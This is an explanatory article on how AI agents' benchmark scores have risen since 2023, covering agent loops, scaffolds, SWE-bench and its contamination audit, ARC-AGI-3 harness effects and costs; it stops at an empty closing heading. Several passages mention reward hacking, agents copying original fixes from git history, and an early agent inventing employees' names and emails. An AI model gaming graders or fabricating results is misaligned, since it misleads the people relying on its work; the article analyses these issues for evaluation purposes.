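# Progress of AI agents on software and web tasks since 2023, and how far the gains hold up in use

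## What an AI agent is and how its work is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Software around the model can turn some of that text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button on a web page, and return the results to the model. The model then picks its next action, and this repeats until the model ends the task or runs out of budget. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a defined way of scoring each one.

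AI agents' scores have risen steeply since 2023. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, they rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. How far these gains carry over to everyday use depends on what the scores measure, which is easiest to see by looking at a single attempt.

### The agent loop

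*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the basic design works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message.

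The software that does all this is the scaffold, also called a harness. It supplies the tools, runs the loop and manages the agent's memory. Codex sends the whole history of the session with every query, so the prompt grows with each step. The prompt must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one query, so when a session gets too long Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. This repetition uses many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 3,000 attempts at coding tasks by the OpenHands agent used 3.44 billion tokens, or more than a million per attempt.

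### One attempt at a bug

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes complete logs of several attempts by an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Researchers use the word "trajectory" for such a log, which records all the agent's actions and their results in one attempt. The model is long out of date, but the agent used the same loop that Bolin describes.

One of the logs concerns a real bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint can flag reminders left in comments, such as "TODO", and users can choose their own reminder words. A user reported that pylint ignored any reminder made up entirely of punctuation. When the chosen words were "YES" and "???", it flagged a comment beginning "YES:" but not one beginning "???:".

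The agent first reproduced the problem. It created a file with the two comments, ran pylint on it and got one warning instead of two. To find the responsible code, it searched the project for "--notes", the option that sets the reminder words. The search failed because the search program treated the two dashes as the start of one of its own options. The agent correctly diagnosed the problem from the error message, but then ran the same command again and got the same result. On the third try it searched for "notes" without the dashes and got 24 matches, nine of them in a single file.

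The agent opened that file, scrolled down and found the line that defines what counts as a reminder. The line required a "word boundary" after the reminder word, a point where a letter or digit meets some other kind of character. No such point exists between a question mark and a colon, so "???" could never match. The agent rewrote the rule to accept either the end of the line or any character other than a letter, digit or underscore. It ran pylint again, got both warnings, deleted its test file and submitted the change. The attempt took about a dozen tool calls.

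A grader then determines whether the attempt succeeded. The grader can be a test, a script, another model or a person. For bug reports of this kind, taken from the SWE-bench benchmark, it is a set of tests: the ones that failed because of the bug must now pass, and the ones that passed before must still pass. The pylint fix met both conditions. Yang and colleagues still had doubts about it, because the project's own fix was stricter and allowed only a colon, a space or the end of the text after the reminder. A comment that begins "TODO-list" sets off a warning only under the agent's version, and the tests did not cover such cases.

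An attempt to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, went worse. The agent reproduced the bug, then looked for the code behind it in a file that did not exist. A search for "Derivative" matched more than 182 files. The agent later searched for "class Derivative" and got a single result, but that definition was hundreds of lines long. It scrolled through the file until its budget ran out and never submitted anything.

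Web agents run in the same loop with different tools. WebArena (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. In one task, the user wants a forum post asking whether one needs a car in New York. The agent receives each page as text in which every button and field has a number, and it replies with actions such as clicking on element 1582 or typing into a box. A script then looks up the newest post and checks that it is in the New York forum and contains the words "a car in NYC".

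### From attempts to scores

An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts that the grader accepts, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Papers on coding agents often call it the resolve rate. Most headlines about agents use this number, which is reliable only if the grader judges attempts correctly.

A good grader checks what the agent did and ignores its own account of the work. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

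Even so, graders can be too lenient or too strict. The pylint tests may have passed incorrect work. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that the instructions for some tasks left out where to save a script, but the tests checked only one location, so an agent could do the job and still fail. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

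### The agents of 2023

Agents became widely known in the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT at the end of March. It used GPT-4 to generate a list of tasks, put them in order and carry them out with plug-ins, as the blogger thezvi explained in *On AutoGPT*. A similar program, BabyAGI, followed within days. According to Fortune (2023), such software could plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or create and operate a content marketing business.

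AutoGPT collected more than 100,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a month. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reported that figure and called the traction "undeniable", but even this venture capital firm found it unclear how useful such programs were for real tasks. New Atlas' *The insane promise* said people would claim AutoGPT had made them a whole website when it had produced only a contact form on a coloured background. A developer told Fast Company Middle East that an agent assigned to research the market for waterproof shoes had drifted into researching shoelaces, and that agents could not tell when they were going in a loop.

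METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, built and tested four agents based on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It aimed to match roughly the performance of publicly available agents. Each agent tried the same 12 tasks once, and a person judged the results. Of the 48 attempts, 9 succeeded and 3 partly succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system, two made a phone call through an online service, two found a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the day's most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

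The agents often had a sensible plan but lacked a way to recover when a step went wrong. One of them, looking for the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election, did not scroll far enough down the page and decided to wait until the results were out. Another invented the names and email addresses of employees it was supposed to find. In the longest run the paper describes, an agent had to use a fake email to obtain the university login of a student who had agreed to this. Over more than a hundred actions, it researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the login page and got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a web-hosting site.

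Twelve tasks with one attempt each give only a rough picture, but WebArena found a similar result with 812 tasks. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of them, while people completed 78.24% of a sample. Kinniment and colleagues also warned against treating their result as the limit of what the models could do. They had not trained the models further, and they thought it plausible that better scaffolds would improve agents rapidly, because looping and making things up seemed sensitive to how the scaffold presented information to the model.

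### Substantial or overstated?

Agents now pass tests that were far beyond the agents of 2023. People who ask whether that progress is substantial or overstated may mean quite different things, so the question is too broad to settle with evidence. It breaks down into four narrower questions.

An agent's score can rise even when its model has not improved. On one set of 300 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with the search and editing commands that Yang and colleagues designed for it. This is why Anthropic says that a test of "an agent" is a test of the model and the scaffold together. Small changes to an agent's instructions can also affect its score. The WebArena agents were told to stop if a task seemed impossible, and with this instruction GPT-4 gave up on more than half of the tasks that were possible. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the instruction,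 GPT-4's success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

Gains from a better scaffold or prompt are real for users even if the model has not improved. Gains from contamination or reward hacking do not benefit them. Contamination means that the benchmark's tasks or solutions were in the model's training data, so the model may be recalling an answer. Reward hacking means satisfying the grader without doing the task. It is common enough that METR looks for it in every evaluation and has several people review suspicious runs, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Even people who build agents can have trouble telling these causes apart. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two engineers at Google, describes developers who see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why.

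An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because a model's output varies from run to run. An agent with a 50% success rate could always solve the same half of the tasks, or it could have an even chance on each. The first kind is much easier to work with, since users can learn which tasks to give it. Real agents seem to fall in between. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

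An agent that succeeds three times in four has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Researchers write this measure as pass^k, here with k equal to 3. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average also hides other differences, such as whether a failure is a formatting mistake or a deleted database. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

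Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs, so gains on them may not carry over to real work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, with a result that a program can check, and says they are "cleaner" than most paid work. It compares the agent to a new hire or a freelancer with no knowledge of the project, which is a lower bar than an experienced employee. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of by automatic tests. One attempt that Yang and colleagues logged suggests why. The agent fixed a bug in a popular Python library and passed the tests, but a maintainer might well have sent the fix back because it included new code for something the library already had a function for.

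No benchmark can measure whether an agent's work leads to more finished output, because a benchmark ends when the work is graded. Measuring that takes studies of developers and companies over weeks or months. A working patch still has to be reviewed before it reaches users, and if checking the agent's work takes as long as doing it, the agent has saved no time. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying its output.

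The same agent can do well on one measure and poorly on another. A model may have improved a great deal and still fail one time in four. That failure rate may be tolerable in programming, where tests catch many of the errors with little effort, but unacceptable in a refunds department, where customers find them. An agent may also do good work on real bug reports without raising a team's output, if the team has too few reviewers. So a record score is weak evidence of higher output, and a study that finds no increase in output does not show that the scores were wrong.

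## Where the gains come from: models, tools, scaffolds and compute

An agent's score can rise because the model improves, its tools improve, the rest of the scaffold organises its work better, or it uses more compute on each attempt. Researchers measure how much one of these contributes by changing it and keeping the other three fixed. Product launches often change several at once, so announcements are a poor guide to where a gain came from. Controlled comparisons suggest that better models account for most of the progress on coding tasks since 2024. Scaffolds have made the biggest difference where an agent would otherwise lose track of its own earlier work.

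### Early gains from prompts and tools

Most agents still follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a short thought, takes an action, reads the result, then repeats. In a thought, it might split the goal into steps or note where it has already searched. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best run with thoughts completed 71% of the tasks. The best run with actions alone completed 45%, so thoughts added 26 percentage points, though most of the success did not depend on them. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a ReAct agent bought a product that met all the user's requirements in 40% of 500 attempts.

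The ReAct pattern needs a capable model. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) used ReAct prompts with two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 12.8% of ALFWorld tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter model completed 31.2%. Both scored below the 45% that the original ReAct paper's model reached without thoughts, though the two papers' set-ups differ in detail.

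Yang and colleagues raised the share of tasks GPT-4 Turbo solved from 11% to 18% by changing the tools it used. Their interface had an editor that replaced a range of lines and rejected edits with syntax errors, a viewer that showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and a search command that returned at most 50 results. It also shortened tool results older than the last five to one line each. They then removed or replaced parts of the interface one at a time to see which mattered. The agent solved 10.3% of the tasks without the editor, 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files, and 15.0% when the full history stayed in the prompt.

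Yang and colleagues found that an agent did worse with one kind of search tool than with none. The tool stepped through matches one by one, as the search box in a text editor does. The agent solved 12.0% of the tasks with it and 15.7% with no search tool, because it tended to look at every match and use up its budget. People skip irrelevant matches without much effort, but a model has to process all the text in its prompt, and irrelevant text can make its next choice worse. The test had 300 tasks, so one percentage point is three tasks, and the smaller differences may be noise.

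### Better models

Newer models do well without most of those aids. Mini-SWE-agent, a later scaffold from the same group, gives the model little more than an ordinary command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of its coding tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. The full SWE-agent, which has extra tools, improved from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. The scaffold stayed the same in each comparison, so both gains of about 24 points came from the change of model, though contamination may explain part of them.

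The survey also found that a more complex scaffold does not predict a better score. One likely reason is that later models make fewer of the mistakes that the interface built for GPT-4 Turbo was designed to prevent.

Models improve in two broad ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, and for agents an important part of this is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which are tasks that a program can grade. It works roughly as follows:

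1. The developer collects tasks with automatic graders, such as a project with a bug and the tests that a correct fix must pass.
2. The model attempts each task several times inside a scaffold.
3. The grader gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices it made in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

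One common method, group relative policy optimization, compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the same task. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25. Many versions then divide by the spread of the rewards. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

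The model can learn the right steps without being shown them. If attempts that start by reproducing the bug pass more often, the model will learn to start that way. But it learns whatever the grader rewards, and a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug earns the same reward as a good one.

Coding suits this method because software projects already come with tests, which run quickly and cost little. Mathematics problems with known answers suit it too. A marketing plan is much harder to grade because its results may take months to appear and they depend on many other things. Developers can pay experts to judge such work, but this is slow. They can also have another model grade it against written criteria, but the agent may then learn to get high grades from that model without doing better work. This is a reason to expect faster progress on coding than on work that is hard to check,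 where agents' judgment is still weaker.

The results in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model, fit this expectation only loosely. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, up from 55.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal database migration tasks, the score rose from 42.7% to 63.9%. The gains were only about three points on internal design tasks and on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. But GPT-6 Astra also gained less than two points on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, so the large gains did not extend to all checkable work.

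### What current scaffolds do

Much of a modern scaffold deals with memory. When Codex shortens a long history, a step called compaction, it can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in which the agent keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything the notes lack. Many coding agents also use memory files, text files that hold instructions and findings between sessions.

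Sub-agents are another way to save space. The main agent gives part of the job to a second copy of the model, which starts with an empty context window. If that part is to find where a program checks passwords, the sub-agent may read fifty files and return a single paragraph. This keeps the main agent's prompt short, but the main agent then has to work from the paragraph instead of the files.

Scaffolds also help agents catch mistakes. They can have the agent run tests before it finishes, or return an error message and let it try again. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University, runs many agents under the same conditions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for checking and recovery in its logs of 1,634 attempts on three benchmarks. Agents that checked their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on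 the benchmark. Agents that recovered from a failed tool call or a missed instruction also did considerably better. These are correlations, and easy tasks may simply be easier to check and recover from, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much a self-testing step would add.

In an experiment reported in *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of a coding scaffold using the same model. One kept the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the context window filled up, and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, and the second version's settings also helped three other models. The conditions were harsh, though, with a context window of 20,480 tokens and a limit of eight minutes per attempt. GPT-4 Turbo already had a window of 128,000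 tokens in 2024.

The effect can be much smaller in other settings. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), from the company Sentient Labs, tested three scaffolds with two models on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. The main difference was in token use, which varied 40-fold per solved task. The combinations that used more tokens had more turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command.

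Other comparisons found larger gaps. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a test in which the choice of scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning. It also cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of the models changed with the scaffold. In the survey's figures, GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the coding tasks with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, apparently because Agentless leads the model through a fixed sequence of steps and leaves it fewer decisions to make.

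A scaffold built for one benchmark has an advantage there that may not carry over to other work. Kapoor and colleagues wrote a general scaffold and compared it with specialised ones. The specialised scaffold won 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. Its instructions were written for those tasks and would be less useful for a different job. A scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, had an unfair advantage because its worked examples included actual test tasks. They discovered this in the logs after they had paid for the runs, and threw the results out.

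### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

The best-known scaffold effect of 2026 is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

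OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, neither of which is specific to puzzle games. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other compacted context instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used one sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The gap held at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

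| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | OpenAI's memory features: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness, but hardly at all when the model's reasoning was retained. Each run with retained reasoning also cost less than its counterpart with the standard harness. A likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reach the same conclusions again on every turn, which takes more effort and costs more.

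The model also improved a great deal. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. If ARC Prize kept the harness and the games the same, the new model accounts for 55 points of the gain and the memory features for another 37. Better memory alone would not have been enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with it on the public games. OpenAI's launch table makes the model's share look larger because it compares GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on OpenAI's harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. A footnote discloses the harness used for GPT-6 Astra, but readers who miss it may credit the model with the full 92-point gain.

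### Paying for a higher score

Anyone can also raise an agent's score by using more compute on each task, letting the agent think for longer, take more actions or make several attempts. The gains from longer thinking depend on both training and compute, because reinforcement learning teaches models to make good use of long reasoning and the user pays for the extra tokens.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If each of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had an independent 55.9% chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four (1 − 0.441⁴). It fell far short because it kept failing the same tasks. Extra attempts help only with tasks that the model can sometimes solve, and the user still needs a way to identify the successful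 attempt. Tests can identify it for some bug fixes, but a person may have to read all four versions of a report or design.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) concluded that comparisons between agents must control for cost, because otherwise researchers have a reason to build "extremely costly agents" just to top a leaderboard. The paper proposed plotting accuracy against cost. The best agents on the plot form the Pareto frontier, where a user can get a higher score only by paying more.

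The Holistic Agent Leaderboard applied this idea to 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Only one of the nine benchmarks had its most expensive model on the frontier. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, two combinations of model and scaffold scored two percentage points apart, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

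Kapoor and colleagues also compared low and high reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting did not improve the score or made it worse. The models were from 2025, and their prices and abilities are out of date, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a higher setting is better. The figures for GPT-6 Astra with its memory features suggest the same.

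Users can spend more to get a higher score, but the cost of any given score is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% per quarter two years later.

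At such rates, an agent that is too expensive to use today may be affordable soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example in which copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 after two years.

The 13-fold figure may not apply to agents. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and none tests work on software projects or websites. For coding, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the cost of a given score on the Aider Polyglot benchmark halves every one to two and a half months, depending on the statistical method. That is faster than Epoch AI's rate, equivalent to halving about every three months, but the post's data covered a short period.

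Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a more cautious result by comparing list prices across the market, adjusted for the models' capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with almost all of the decline coming before 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu follows the whole range of models on sale, so their estimates measure different things. Zhu also says that the task data cover too few models to test Epoch AI's estimate. But the price per task is what matters to someone running agents, because the bill stays the same if a new model costs half as much per token and uses twice as many tokens.

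### Does the score belong to the model?

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, states a common objection. Critics argue that a score so dependent on the surrounding software is weak evidence of the model's ability. ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface, and that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies.

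OpenAI replies that tests should use the settings its customers get. This is a good answer for ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI's harness gave the model no hints about the games and no extra tools for playing them. It let the model keep conclusions it had reached by itself. People would also do worse at a puzzle if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

The reply is weaker when the scaffold itself contributes to the result. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game, the model wrote a route finder, a program to predict the movements of patrols and another to check those predictions. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help. The reply also fails if the company tested a different system from the one users buy. According to the survey, the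 scores that companies report for Claude and Gemini models are 2 to 4 points higher than the best open-source results for the same generation, partly because the companies choose among several candidate answers and use more compute.

Comparisons between models are the hardest to make fair. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a test using only one of them would have favoured one company. If each company uses its own scaffold, the scores compare products and don't show how much of the difference comes from the models. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled as coming from a standard scaffold or a company's own. Buyers can use the score closest to the product on offer, and researchers can use the standard-scaffold score to check whether models have improved.

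## Coding benchmarks from SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench is the best-known test of coding agents, and companies have long quoted a score on one of its versions when launching a model. Its tasks are bug reports and feature requests that programmers have already resolved, which makes the tasks easy to collect and quick to grade. But the answers are also on the public internet, where a model can learn them in training or an agent can look them up.

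### How a SWE-bench task is made

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. Maintainers review the changes and decide whether to merge them into the project.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from pull requests. They collected about 90,000 from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

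The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, but not the tests. As with the pylint bug, it must pass both the tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing and the tests that passed all along, which typically number about 50.

The issues average 195 words and the projects 438,000 lines of code, while the original fixes average 33 lines. Much of the work is therefore finding where to make a small change.

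Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. The tests can therefore fail a correct solution that differs from that fix, or miss a mistake, as they may have done with the pylint fix.

### From 2% to 80.9%

In the original paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model, which was not working as an agent, wrote its whole change in one go without running any code. At one setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. But when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it still solved only 4.8%, so poor search was not the main problem. In 2024, Yang and colleagues' SWE-agent, which could search and run the code itself, solved 12.5%.

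Agents failed some tasks because the issues were vague or the tests rejected good fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and released 500 that they judged fair as SWE-bench Verified (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, August 2024). This subset soon replaced the full set as the standard test. The best agents solved roughly half of it in early 2025, 74.9% that summer and 80.9% by February 2026.

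The rise from 2% to 80.9% compares scores from two different tests. A model without tools scored 2% on the full SWE-bench set, while agents scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that OpenAI had picked for clarity. Comparing scores on Verified alone is fairer, and those still rose about 30 points in a year.

Verified is also fairly easy by professional standards. As Epoch AI points out, the benchmark mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects. In 161 of its 500 tasks, the original fix changed only one or two lines.

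### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed in the six months before February 2026, with the best score rising by only six points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

The audit covered 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person.

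In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. One issue concerned a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The user wanted it to read "type hints", which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests load it by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that names the function something else fails.

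In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the issue didn't describe. One pull request to SymPy, the algebra library, fixed three bugs in the same function, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only tasks that its model did not reliably solve, and found flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the other tasks are sound, an agent that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best agents were already close to that score, which would explain why progress had slowed.

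OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new option called "edit_only" in Django, a framework for building websites, although the issue does not specify it. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the option from a later version of Django and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it.

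To see how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about every task on the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's original fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django login problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to produce the fix and details of the issue.

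OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to do the same.

The audit shows that contamination exists, but not how much it raises scores. A model that can recite a fix under questioning might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI published striking examples, but not the share of tasks on which each model showed strong signs of memorization. The 31 suspicious tasks are about 6% of the benchmark, which gives a rough idea of the scale for one model.

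*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) was similarly cautious about SWE-bench Verified, finding it broadly susceptible to contamination but with fewer confirmed incidents. It re-examined an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, in which models were much better at naming the file to change in Verified tasks than in projects outside the benchmark. Memorization would explain the gap, but so would clearer issue descriptions, since OpenAI had chosen the Verified tasks for their clarity.

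Agents can also get the answer without remembering it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found issues on Verified in which the user had already written out the full fix. It also found agents that copied the original fix from the project's git history, the record of every change to the code. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), patches often pass SWE-bench's tests but are still incorrect. These problems raise scores, whereas overly strict tests lower them, so a score of 80.9% could be too high or too low.

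### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, built much like those in the original SWE-bench but larger. It excludes fixes of ten lines or fewer. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, and some tasks could take a professional several days.

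To avoid hidden requirements, people rewrote each issue, added a list of what the solution must do and gave any names that the tests expect. To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues divided the tasks into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks, which anyone can download.
- The held-out set has 858 similar tasks from other open-source projects. Scale AI keeps these private so that it can later check whether models have become too specialised in the public ones.
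- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of start-ups. Scale AI publishes the scores but not the tasks.

All the open-source projects have "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. This is a weaker safeguard than keeping the code secret, because companies can still download public code and train on it despite the licence.

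The best initial score on the public set was 23.3%. In a later round of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.6% and GPT-5 solved 41.8%. GPT-5 was already available when the benchmark came out, so part of that early jump may come from different test settings. Eight months after the first result, the best score was 80.3%.

Scores on the commercial set were much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 17.8%, and GPT-5 scored 15.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, but contamination of the public set could also contribute. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the commercial results cover older models and seem to come from the first round of tests, when the best public score was 23.3%, 5.5 points higher.

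### Broken tasks and leaked answers

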